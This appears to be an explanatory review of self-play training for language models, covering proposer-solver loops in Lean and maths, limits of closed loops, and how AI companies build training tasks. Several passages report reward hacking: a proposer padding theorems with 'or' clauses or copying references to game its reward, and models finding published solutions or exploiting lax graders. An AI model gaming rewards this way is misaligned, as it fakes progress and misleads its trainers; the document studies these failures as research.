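The problems were 3,323 theorems written in Lean. Most began as ordinary maths questions, from school to undergraduate level, which software had translated into Lean. Bailey and colleagues had removed theorems that existing provers could prove easily, and those that other models had disproved or judged impossible to prove.

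Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, has a proposer, a solver and a Guide. All three start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that already had extensive training in Lean. Each round works as follows:

1. For every target theorem that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes one related theorem that should be easier and help with the target.
2. The solver attempts every target and every new theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
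3. The Guide scores each new theorem for its relevance to the target and for clarity.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems that it proves in at most half of its attempts. The proposer trains on its own reward.

If *s* is the share of attempts that prove a new theorem, the proposer's reward for it is

(1 − *s*) × *G*

where *G* is the Guide's score. The first factor becomes zero if every attempt fails, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in that round. The Guide's score is

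*G* = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 sets the whole score to zero.

Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, and the Guide gives the theorem a relevance score of 4, with no complexity or redundancy. The theorem's reward is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. An equally difficult theorem with a complexity score of 3 gets a reward of zero. Because the reward is a product, ideal difficulty can't make up for a contrived statement.

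### What 200 rounds achieved

Bailey and colleagues ran the system for about 200 rounds and fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of target theorems the solver had proved at least once. The curve levels off at 67.1%, which is 7% higher than the ceiling for the best version of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets. Self-play passed that lower ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds.

The ceilings are extrapolations, but the proofs support the result. Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 of the theorems unproved after about 4 million generated outputs. Self-play proved some of these early in the run and almost a tenth of them by 8 million outputs. The solver's success rate on the targets was still rising slowly at the end, whereas it declined in Wang and colleagues' runs.

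After 6.3 million outputs, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proves in four attempts at each. By then the smaller model had attempted each theorem well over a thousand times and trained on its successes. Long training on a chosen set of problems can therefore make up for a model's much smaller size, but this comparison is not evidence that the smaller model is better at proving other theorems.

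### How the proposer collapsed without the Guide

Bailey and colleagues repeated the run without the Guide's score, so the proposer's reward depended only on difficulty. Halfway through, the proposer began to write many more theorems that the solver could use for training, but this did not help the solver prove more targets. Over 80% of the new theorems had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The new theorems' conclusions were also nearly ten times as long.

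A theorem of the form "A or B or C" is true if any one of its parts is true. The proposer can probably adjust the difficulty of such a theorem by adding parts, without introducing any new mathematics. The solver then practices searching through clutter, and the difficulty reward doesn't separate this from useful practice. CompassPlay's proposer exploited a different reward by copying its reference theorem.

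With the Guide, the theorems stayed close to the targets in length and in the share with "or" conclusions. The gain in proofs was smaller than this contrast suggests. The fitted ceiling was 65.5% without the Guide, only 1.6 points lower than with it, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. But the version with the Guide was ahead throughout the run, and the gap might have widened in a longer one, since the proposer without the Guide collapsed only in the second half.

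Showing the proposer an unsolved target mattered more. With only a general prompt, and neither a target nor the Guide, the proposer wrote many suitably difficult theorems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

People had to work out what a bad theorem looks like and describe it to the Guide. Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, read the theorems it produced, identified their flaws and revised the Guide's prompt to penalize them. The final prompt tells the Guide to give high complexity scores to conclusions with several unrelated "or" clauses, a standard the Guide then applied hundreds of thousands of times. The Guide also stays fixed during training. Bailey and colleagues expect that it would have to learn in order to help with the hardest problems, because the kind of practice that helps will change as the solver improves.

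### A frozen proposer and a predictable solver

Leaving the proposer untrained is a simpler way to stop it from exploiting its reward. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof does this with a fixed Gemini model. In Bailey and colleagues' test, a frozen proposer gave better results than ordinary reinforcement learning, but worse than a trained proposer with or without the Guide. The number of useful practice theorems shrank as the solver mastered the kinds that the proposer could write, although the quality of the theorems did not collapse.

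A trained proposer needs a solver whose results vary. Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares attempts within a group. The solver's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell rapidly. Its eight attempts at a theorem became so alike that they usually all passed or all failed. The proposer gets no reward either way, so it had almost no signal to learn from. Self-play with CISPO reached essentially the same ceiling as CISPO without a proposer.

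Their usual algorithm avoided this by training the solver only on theorems it proved in at most half of its attempts, so training did not keep reinforcing proofs the solver already found easily. The solver's entropy stayed stable, and the proposer could learn to write theorems with a range of pass rates. A problem in the solver can therefore look like a problem in the proposer, and a better reward for the proposer won't fix it.

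### New wording for old problems

An exploited reward is fairly easy to spot in Lean, because the "or" clauses are visible in the statement. A collapse can be harder to see when the maths questions are in ordinary language. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero's penalty for similar wording fell from round to round, which suggests growing variety. Over the same rounds, however, the share of questions that GPT-4o judged to be duplicates of earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%. The prompt told GPT-4o to count any shared technique and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt, so the rise is more informative than the percentages themselves.

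Li and colleagues identify two ways the proposer can avoid the penalty. The penalty covers only the current batch, so the proposer can rotate among old patterns from one round to the next. It can also reword a question without changing the skill needed to solve it. For example, a puzzle that gives the total heads and legs of some chickens and rabbits needs the same pair of equations as one about the wheels of cars and motorcycles.

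R-Diverse addresses each problem. It stores all the usable questions from earlier rounds and penalizes a new question that closely resembles any one of them or is too similar to the collection as a whole. To compare skills instead of wording, it first has another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, translate each question into a short Python program that would solve it, with neutral variable names. The questions about chickens and cars then become almost the same program. Stored questions also make up 30% of the solver's training set, so that it does not forget earlier skills.

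After five rounds, R-Diverse had raised the average maths score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6 to 52.6, while the score with R-Zero had fallen back to 42.9. On the 8-billion-parameter model, R-Diverse reached 56.5 and R-Zero ended at 53.1. Removing the memory penalty and the repeated questions lowered the smaller model's score by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison of skills lowered it by 2.1.

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) also reports a collapse that did not show up in measures of wording. In the paper's R-Zero runs, nearly all of the collapse happened between the first and second rounds. Repetition of phrases barely changed, while measures of meaning and of how much a model could learn from the questions stopped improving.

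Their remedy is to block a random part of the proposer's vocabulary. Before each batch, the system sets the probability of 15% or 25% of tokens to zero, except for those the proposer needs for formatting. The blocked tokens change with each batch, so the proposer can't settle into a fixed template. Sampling more randomly did not work, because at high settings the proposer could no longer write enough valid questions to fill a batch.

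The table shows average scores on six maths tests after five rounds.

| Model | Untrained | R-Zero | 15% of tokens blocked | 25% of tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 30.1 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.9 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 43.8 |

The larger model gained 4.4 points over R-Zero, which by then had almost no advantage over the untrained model. The smaller model gained one point from mild blocking but lost nearly two from stronger blocking, perhaps because it had too little capacity to work around the blocked tokens.

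In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced a rapid loss of variety to a software setting rather than to learning. They studied models that train repeatedly on their own text. When every request in a batch used the same random draws, and every generation repeated them, the share of distinct four-token phrases fell to between 4.5% and 38% by the third generation in seven models. Changing either condition kept the share near 98% in the two models where they tested this. Their experiments did not involve reinforcement learning, but the same setting could affect a self-play run, so it is worth ruling out before attributing a loss of variety to learning.

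### Separating bad tasks from wrong labels

R-Zero's votes get less accurate while its questions become more repetitive, so either could cause its decline. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) varied the tasks and the grades separately, using Absolute Zero's deduction tasks, in which the solver predicts a program's output. The experiments varied the tasks by turning the filter for crashing or inconsistent programs on or off, and the grades by basing the solver's reward on either the true output or agreement among its 16 answers.

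A repeat of the experiment used a tiny programming language in which a program can have only one result. The table shows the solver's final accuracy, with a range where two different rewards for the proposer were tried.

| Solver's reward | Python, filtered | Python, unfiltered | Tiny language, filtered | Tiny language, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 14% | 14% | 53% | 53% |
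| True output | 71% | under 1% | 61% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | 67% | under 1% | 60–63% | 18–38% |

In Python, bad tasks were enough to ruin training even when the solver's reward came from running the code. The proposer filled the training set with programs whose output depended on chance or on how Python displays numbers, which no solver could learn to predict. Such programs can't exist in the tiny language. There, without the filter, the solver held its level when its reward was based on true outputs, but got much worse when the reward was based on agreement. So self-generated grades can also cause a collapse by themselves.

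With the filter on, even rewards based on agreement worked nearly as well as true ones. Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering tasks matters more than designing the reward. This is good advice for tasks made from programs, but R-Zero has no equally strict filter because a maths question in words has no program to run twice. Even with the filter, the stable runs levelled off, which Pu and colleagues attribute to the proposer's limited ability to come up with new problems.

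Dineen and colleagues separated the effect of repetitive questions from that of wrong labels in natural-language maths. Their solver trained on the proposer's answers, and for the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of those answers that were correct fell from 81% to 38% over five rounds. Blocking 25% of the tokens lowered the final share to 32% but produced a better solver.

They then took the questions from the last round of each run and kept only those whose answers GPT-5-mini could independently confirm. A new copy of Qwen3-4B-Base trained on the confirmed questions from ordinary R-Zero averaged 38.2 on seven maths tests, while one trained on those from the run with blocked tokens averaged 41.3. Wrong labels can't explain this difference, so variety matters even when the answers are right. The size of the gain is uncertain because most of it came from two of the seven tests.

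The untrained model had scored only 30.1, so a new model learned a great deal even from R-Zero's repetitive questions once the wrong answers were gone. Questions that are nearly useless to a solver that has practised on similar ones for five rounds may still be useful to another model.

### Raising the peak or delaying the decline

Stopping early protects a model from the decline but can't improve it beyond its peak. It still helped the most in Wang and colleagues' system, which also gives more weight to questions and answers that their small model predicts poorly. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average maths score was 50.2 with neither measure, 51.3 with the weighting alone, 52.5 with stopping alone and 53.6 with both.

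More varied questions raise the peak, but the one long comparison suggests they don't prevent the decline. R-Diverse improved in all five rounds its developers ran. In Wang and colleagues' 15-round test, its accuracy peaked at 49.9% in round 8 and ended at 45.5%. The peak was about one percentage point higher than R-Zero's and came one round earlier, but both methods then lost 4.4 points. Nobody has published a run of similar length with blocked tokens.

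Self-Guided Self-Play has the best evidence of a higher ceiling, because it kept finding new proofs for much longer and proved theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning did not. Lean ruled out wrong labels, the solver's algorithm kept its proof attempts varied, and the Guide kept the practice theorems clean. Unlike R-Zero, it also had a large set of unsolved problems from outside the loop to direct the proposer's work.

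To test whether outside problems would help, Wang and colleagues continued training after their stopping rule had ended self-play, using questions from public maths collections. They chose questions that were unlike the last round's material and resembled those the model got wrong. They took only the questions, so the model still wrote the solutions and voted on the answers. The average score rose from 53.6 to 55.7. The model could therefore still learn from its own grades when self-play ran short of useful questions.

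## Whether a closed loop can teach a model anything new

Outside questions improved Wang and colleagues' results, which suggests that a closed loop, where tasks and grades come only from the model itself, may eventually stop teaching the model anything new. A mathematical argument supports such a limit, and there is a good reply to it, but the argument and the reply concern different kinds of knowledge.

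### The argument for a limit

Suppose a model finished its training before an election. It can write a thousand questions about the election, answer them and train on the answers, but none of this will reveal who won. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, makes the point exact. If *W* is a fact about the world, *M* is the model and *M*′ is the same model after training on its own outputs, then

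*I*(*W*; *M*′) ≤ *I*(*W*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality holds as long as nothing that carries information about *W* enters the loop. Random sampling doesn't help, because the random draws have nothing to do with the election.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept this limit and try to explain why self-training works anyway. They propose that a model contains knowledge it can't easily use, and that self-training brings this out by making the model more likely to give the responses it already scores highly. They call this process sharpening. In most of their analysis, the score is the probability that the model assigns to the whole response.

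A model may need training to give its own most likely response, because it writes one token at a time and choosing the most likely token at each step can miss the most likely response. Suppose a response begins with token A with probability 0.6 and with token B with probability 0.4. If A has ten equally likely continuations, each complete response has a probability of 0.06. If B has one continuation with a probability of 0.9, that response has a probability of 0.36, but a model that always picks the most likely next token will start with A. Finding the most likely response can require an impractical amount of searching, while computing the probability of a given response is easy. Training can store the results of the search in the model's weights.

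Huang and colleagues tested this by sampling 50 responses to each question and keeping the most likely one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often gave more accurate answers than choosing the most likely token at each step. Training models on the selected responses also improved their accuracy.

Sharpening helps only if the responses a model scores highly tend to be correct. Otherwise it makes the model more confident in its mistakes, as majority voting does when most of the votes are wrong. Huang and colleagues prove that imitating the best samples also requires good coverage, meaning that the model produces good responses often enough for sampling to find them, but that a method that explores unusual responses can sometimes work without good coverage.

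### What computation can add

The standard counterexample to the claim that a closed loop can't teach a model anything new is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules of the game and the training algorithm are both short, so by the usual measures of information the trained network contains almost nothing new. Someone with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from the network, because they could work out perfect play from the rules. Real players can't do that, so the megabytes of strategy in its weights are valuable to them.

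Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information that takes the learner's limits into account. Consider every program *P* that can predict the data within a given amount of computing time, and choose the one that minimizes

length of *P* + average number of bits needed to encode the data using *P*

The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with this time limit can extract. The remaining bits encode the part of the data that still looks random to that learner.

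Language models trained to predict cellular automata illustrate the difference. Each automaton starts with a random row of 64 cells and repeatedly updates every cell based on its own state and its two neighbours' states. The models had to predict the row after 48 updates. With one rule, they soon predicted it perfectly, so there was little to learn. With another, they made no progress because the result looked random. With a third, they kept improving as training continued. The three programs are almost identical and take the same time to run, so how much a model can learn depends on which computation produced the data as well as how much computing that took.

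The mathematics supports only part of this reply. Finzi and colleagues prove that a short program can produce data that look random to any learner with limited time, but a learner gains nothing from such data. The evidence that computation can create learnable structure comes from experiments and from cases such as AlphaZero. High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with any particular task.

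The two arguments are compatible. The data-processing inequality rules out learning facts that nothing in the loop determines, such as the election result. It doesn't prevent a model from learning the consequences of what the loop already contains, because these don't count as new information. The best move in a chess position follows from the rules, and a theorem follows from the axioms, even if the move or the proof is hard to find.

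AlphaZero had a perfect verifier, since the rules of the game determine who has won. Its success is therefore better evidence for loops that run code or check proofs than for R-Zero, which relies on majority votes among the model's own answers. A verifier can reward a correct answer that the model considers unlikely, whereas sharpening the model toward answers it already favors would make that answer rarer.

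### Keeping the supply of learnable information growing

In a position paper, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that self-play can continue to improve a model only if each round's data contain more learnable information than the last. They propose three conditions for this:

- **Roles of unequal strength that improve together.** Writing and checking tasks should be easier than solving them, so that a weaker proposer and grader can train a stronger solver. The solver's progress must then carry over to the other two roles, or the tasks will become too easy.
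- **Growing capacity.** As the tasks become richer, the model needs more parameters or more time to reason, or it can't absorb what they contain.
- **Seeking outside information.** The system should look for documents and other sources that suit its current weaknesses, instead of sampling from a fixed collection.

Liu and colleagues measured learnable information in Absolute Zero's three types of programming task. They trained a model on the tasks and recorded how much its loss on each token fell between its first exposure to that token and the end of training. Noise and text that the model already predicts well both add little to the total, because the loss on them barely falls. This avoids a weakness of Wang and colleagues' measure, under which nonsense could count as useful new material.

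Induction tasks, in which the solver must write a program from examples, contained much more learnable information than the other two types. During repeated self-play, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of rising. The solver also got worse, and the proposer's problems became repetitive.

This is evidence that an ordinary loop fails to meet the requirement, but Liu and colleagues didn't build a system that satisfies all three conditions and show that it keeps improving. The need for growing capacity is particularly uncertain. In their measurements, larger solvers extracted more learnable information up to a point, then less, which they attribute to memorization. Self-Guided Self-Play kept finding new proofs with a model of fixed size. Liu and colleagues also caution that accuracy still matters, because a model may learn structure that doesn't help with the task.

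### When the number of proved theorems can keep growing

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes conditions under which a loop with a verifier never runs out of theorems to learn. It models mathematics as an infinite graph in which each point is a theorem and links join similar theorems. In each round, the proposer moves from proved theorems to some of their neighbours. The solver tries to prove these, a proof checker checks its attempts, and a new solver trains on the proofs that pass.

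The result depends on five assumptions:

1. The loop starts with some theorems and their proofs.
2. After training on enough proved theorems from any collection, the solver can prove all but a small share ε of that collection, with a success rate of at least *p* on each.
3. A solver's success rates on two linked theorems differ by at most *p*/2. If it proves one theorem at rate *p*, it will prove each neighbour at a rate of at least *p*/2, so a moderate number of attempts should produce a proof.
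4. The proposer can find the neighbours of any theorem.
5. The graph is well connected. For any finite set of theorems, add up how many links each one has. The number of links leading out of the set must be at least 1/κ of this total, where κ is a constant.

If ε is less than 1/(2κ²), the number of theorems the solver can prove grows exponentially. The guaranteed minimum is multiplied in each round by

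((1 − ε) ÷ (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²

Suppose each theorem has four neighbours and the links form no loops. Then at least half of the links from the theorems in any finite set lead outside it, so κ = 2 and ε must be below 12.5%. If ε is 5%, the guaranteed minimum grows by about 18% per round and doubles roughly every four rounds.

Suppose the theorems form a chain, each linked only to the one before and the one after. However many consecutive theorems the solver has proved, only two links lead to new ones, so no constant κ satisfies the fifth assumption. The proposer can reach at most two new theorems per round, so growth is no longer exponential.

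Nobody knows whether the theorems within reach of a real solver are connected more like the tree or the chain. The second assumption is also very strong, because it requires the same kind of solver to master any collection of theorems from the same number of examples, however varied it becomes. This leaves out the capacity limits that concern Liu and colleagues.

A solver could keep proving new theorems without any new ideas, by proving endless variations on the same arithmetic problem. Chen and Li therefore also count the unproved theorems within a few links of a proved one, and design a proposer that favours steps towards unexplored parts of the graph. Without such guidance, a real proposer can fill its output with clutter. Bailey and colleagues' proposer did this by joining unrelated statements with "or".

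### Pretraining without natural data

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tested how much a model can learn when it starts with no knowledge of the world. Their system has a generator, which acts as the proposer, and a learner. Both are small networks with random initial weights. Each round works as follows:

1. The generator writes programs in a very simple language that can express any computation, given enough time and memory.
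2. A computer runs the programs, which output sequences of bytes.
3. The learner trains to predict each byte from the ones before it.
4. The generator trains by reinforcement learning to write programs that help the learner progress.

Rewarding difficulty alone would encourage programs that output random bytes. Cowsik and colleagues instead give a high reward when the learner's gradient on an output aligns strongly with the overall change in the learner's weights during the second half of training so far. CompassPlay compares gradients in a similar way, but uses reference problems instead of the learner's own history.

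The learner never trained on natural data, but its predictions of text, images, speech, music and code improved steadily with more self-play. The loss followed the formula

*L* = *E* + *A* × *C*⁻ᵇ

where *C* is the amount of computing, *E* is a floor that more computing can't lower, and *A* and *b* are constants. A larger exponent *b* means that the loss approaches its floor faster. The table compares the exponents with published values for models trained directly on each kind of data.

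| Data | Self-play | Ordinary pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Images (two encodings) | 0.066 and 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| 8-bit audio | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C code | 0.116 | 0.17 |

For web text, ten times as much self-play removes about 25% of the loss above the floor, compared with 10–20% for ordinary pretraining. But self-play has a higher floor, because a learner that never sees text can't learn the particular words and facts in it, so its faster improvement doesn't make it the better way to learn about text.

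Performance was still low. With 1 million parameters, the learner's loss on web text was 5.34 bits per byte, equivalent to choosing among about 40 equally likely bytes each time. Guessing at random among all 256 possible bytes would give 8 bits, and training on randomly written programs gave 7.75. Larger models did better, but the largest had fewer than 25 million parameters.

Self-play was more useful as preparation for ordinary pretraining. Cowsik and colleagues trained a model with 24.4 million parameters on natural data, starting from either random weights or weights from self-play. Starting from the self-play weights reduced the data needed from 496 million to 320 million tokens for audio, and from 588 million to 421 million for images. Its advantage in loss was much smaller by the end of training. These figures also exclude the tokens used in self-play, as many as 34 billion, so the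 method saves natural data but not necessarily computing time.

The learner did acquire some general abilities. After about eight examples of two numbers followed by their sum, it began to add new pairs correctly. Within 512 rounds, the generator discovered programs that output Fibonacci-like sequences, while a search of 164 million random programs found none.

As with Absolute Zero, "zero data" has a narrow meaning here. Cowsik and colleagues used natural text and DNA to choose the training settings, but did not train on either. They interpret the results as evidence that prediction depends partly on universal patterns, such as copying and nesting, which computation can supply, and partly on facts about a particular world, which the learner can get only from that world.

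### What documents and examples add

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses documents to bring outside information into the loop. One model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer reads a passage and writes a question whose answer comes from the text, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage. The proposer gets the highest reward when half of the solver's attempts are correct. The table shows average scores on maths and general reasoning tests.

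| System | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OctoThinker-3B | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.8 | 43.0 | 14.7 | 20.5 |
| R-Zero | 39.5 | 46.3 | 20.3 | 29.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 | 46.5 | 21.7 | 29.4 |
| Fixed 32-billion-parameter proposer | 43.0 | 45.6 | 21.0 | 28.2 |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 48.7 | 25.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE did better than training on questions from a much larger model. To isolate the effect of the documents, Liu and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model without them. It scored 40.7, compared with 43.9 in the matching run with documents. The documents therefore accounted for about 40% of the gain over the base model, and self-play alone produced the rest.

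The size of SPICE's advantage is uncertain, because its lead over R-Zero on the two Qwen models was less than half as large in the comparison by Wei and colleagues.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from new facts. The solver is trained only on whether its answer was right, so it gets no signal about a fact it never guesses. Multiple-choice questions partly solve this problem, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. But documents also supply more reliable answers and more varied material for reasoning, which may explain some of the benefit. From one passage about the Sun and Moon, the proposer first asked for the Moon's diameter, and later in training asked the solver to calculate the distance to an alien star from the geometry of an eclipse. The later question tests reasoning more than memory.

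R-Few, the system in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), uses a small set of human-labelled examples. Some of them are included in the proposer's prompt when it writes new questions, and the solver can train on them too. With no examples in the prompt, the proposer writes questions as it does in R-Zero, so R-Zero is the natural baseline without human examples.

In Wei and colleagues' table, R-Few beats R-Zero by 2.9 points on maths and 1.1 on general reasoning with the 4-billion-parameter model, and by 1.9 and 0.7 points with the larger model. Some of this advantage may come from differences between the research groups' test set-ups. A few examples can't convey much knowledge of the world, so they probably help mainly by showing the proposer what a good question looks like.

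### Which knowledge needs contact with the world

What a closed loop can teach a model depends on what follows from the information already in the loop, such as the model's knowledge or the verifier's rules.

| Kind of knowledge | What the loop needs |
|---|---|
| Proofs, game strategies and programs that meet an exact specification | A verifier |
| How a particular piece of software behaves | The software or an accurate copy |
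| Recent events and the results of new experiments | Observations or documents |
| What people find helpful or well written | Human judgements |

With a verifier, a model can in principle learn the knowledge in the first row without further outside information, but this may take too long to be practical. The solver must still find some correct answers, and the proposer must keep writing useful tasks.

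Some work draws on several kinds of knowledge. A model might combine facts from its pretraining to suggest that a drug for one disease could treat another. Practice in a closed loop might make it better at producing such ideas, but only a trial can show whether the drug works. In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true without any contact with the world, but it can't determine whether the theorem is worth proving. In Self-Guided Self-Play, people supplied the standard for judging that.

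## What AI companies automate today

Most of the experiments described so far used small models and short runs. Companies that train the largest models work on a far greater scale but publish much less about where their tasks come from. The available evidence consists of interviews with people in the industry, technical reports on open-weight models, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have released about their own research.

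### Who builds tasks and what they cost

In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed people at AI companies and at the start-ups that build environments for them. Mercor, Surge and other firms that once sold mainly human-labelled data now sell environments too, and they can staff a large project faster than an AI company could hire people for it. AI companies also have their own teams building environments, and one founder had recently seen "substantially more in-housing". Working in-house lets an AI company avoid paying a supplier's margin and keep its training priorities confidential.

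Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a complex software engineering task occasionally costs $20,000. Environments cost about $20,000 for a basic replica of a website and about $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack. Exclusive use makes the price four to five times higher. By comparison, the research pipelines for simulated software produced tasks for a few cents to four dollars each in model fees.

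In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, enough to buy a million tasks at $1,000 each. That is still small compared with spending on computing. OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

Demand for human work has kept growing. Mercor's revenue reached $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a report by The Information summarized in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91% of that revenue came from companies that develop foundation models, and Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors.

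Some of these contractors write rubrics, a job that models can also do. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a Mercor project on which several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each question, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform every week. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offer lawyers $400 an hour for this kind of work.

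Prices in China are similar. According to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a record of a real user's actions can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a piece of professional work for about 10,000 yuan. Chinese companies also buy from American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with these suppliers, though the figure covers all training data, not just environments.

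### What buyers complain about

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in a task. For example, a model may search for a published solution. One founder said that checking for such loopholes takes "many many iterations".

The other main difficulty is keeping quality high as the number of tasks grows. Experts are fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work is hard. Website replicas are a particular problem because developers often have a model write the site and never test it properly. One researcher said this had produced many useless environments, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that about half of the tasks on generated websites were impossible.

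Human review doesn't guarantee quality either. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of repository tasks that people had screened. 硅星人 reports that OpenAI examined 138 of the problems and found substantial faults in 59.4% of them.

Buyers can't always tell whether a person wrote the task they are paying for. One researcher asked Barber and Denain how a company can make sure its contractors are "not just using LLMs". 硅星人 mentions unconfirmed accounts of suppliers paying experts to endorse synthetic data. Models therefore probably already write some of the tasks that companies buy as human work, though nobody knows how many.

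Some buyers have started to test a supplier's data by training a model with and without them, and they drop suppliers whose data turn out to be poor. SOAR measures the value of its proposer's questions in much the same way. Both methods have the drawback that every comparison needs a training run.

### Why a cheap task can waste computing

A task costs money to use as well as to build. In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the computing cost of a task over its lifetime:

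cost = tokens per attempt × price per token × attempts per group × number of uses

They expected an attempt to average 500,000 tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens, the price of xAI's Grok 4 at the time, one attempt costs $7.50. A group of 64 attempts costs $480, and using the task in five training runs costs $2,400. They argue that saving a few hundred dollars on a task makes little sense when the computing to train on it costs this much.

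Suppose a company can buy tasks at $100 each, half of which are broken, or at $1,000 each, a tenth of which are broken. The table shows the total cost per working task, including the computing wasted on broken ones.

| When the company drops broken tasks | $100 tasks, half broken | $1,000 tasks, a tenth broken |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $5,000 | $3,800 |
| After the first group of 64 attempts | $3,100 | $3,600 |

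The expensive tasks are the better buy if the company never notices the broken ones, but the cheap tasks are better if it drops every broken task after one group of attempts. The choice therefore depends on how hard faults are to detect. A task that no attempt can pass is easy to spot, although some sound but difficult tasks will look the same. A task whose grader accepts wrong answers is much harder to spot because its pass rate can look normal, and training on it can teach the model to cheat.

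The $2,400 is also a rough estimate. It uses the price a company charges customers for computing, which may be well above the company's own cost. With groups of 16 attempts, as in *DAPO*, the estimate would fall to $600. Erdil and colleagues had an interest in the conclusion, since their company, Mechanize, sells tasks and was hiring engineers to build them.

They predicted that within about a year, AI companies would prefer fewer, carefully made tasks and pay a few thousand dollars for each. The prices Barber and Denain heard about a few months later were mostly lower. Companies spend heavily on experts, but several also generate tasks in bulk.

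### Tasks that models build

The most detailed accounts of bulk generation come from developers of open-weight models. DeepSeek produced more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts to train V3.2, its model of December 2025. *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a set of notes on the technical report, describes how it made three kinds of task:

- **Search:** one model wrote questions based on web pages, a second answered them and a third checked the answers. A reward model then filtered the results.
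- **Coding:** the system collected GitHub issues together with the changes that fixed them, and turned each pair into an environment with tests.
- **General work, such as planning a trip:** an agent built the environment, the tools, the task and the verifier.

No leading company appears to publish the share of its training tasks that models write, but DeepSeek's counts allow an estimate. BestHub's *How DeepSeek‑V3.2's New Agent Architecture Bridges the Gap to Closed‑Source LLMs* lists 50,275 search questions, 24,667 coding tasks, 5,908 notebook tasks and 1,827 general scenarios. Since models wrote the search questions, they wrote at least 59% of the 85,000 prompts. This estimate covers only agent tasks and counts every prompt equally, although a coding task may take up far more of the training than a search question.

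DeepSeek has since automated more of the work of creating coding tasks. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), an agent first determines whether a software project can run in a container (an isolated space on a computer) and whether a program could check changes to it. It then picks a starting point in the project's history, designs several substantial changes, and specifies what should go from failing to passing and what must keep working. In SWE-bench, programmers had already chosen each change and written its tests. DeepSeek's agent does both, so it isn't limited to problems that somebody has already solved.

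People still have some influence over what DeepSeek's system produces. Employees report cases where the model failed or gave a poor answer, and the system turns these reports into new environments. DiagEvo also builds tasks around a model's failures, but it uses another model to find the failures.

*IQuest-Q1* (2026) used its developers' own model to build coding environments from GitHub projects and industrial data. A judging agent then checks that each task runs, that the solution hasn't leaked, and that the instructions, reference solution, environment and verifier agree. The agent repairs faulty tasks and rejects tests that check too little. Buyers complain about the same faults in purchased tasks.

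Specialist work seems to need more human help at the start. For *Micius-Flash* (2026), a model for engineering, experts reviewed real work scenarios from the semiconductor industry. A system then turned these into environments and wrote multi-step tasks. It designs each task using information about the environment, but the agent attempting it gets only the goal and some of the conditions, and has to find the rest with its tools. The developers also used the system to generate game development tasks, which they report were effective too.

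These are all developers' accounts of their own systems. A strong model suggests that enough of its training tasks were sound, but it can't show how many were broken or whether the same amount of training on human-written tasks would have worked better.

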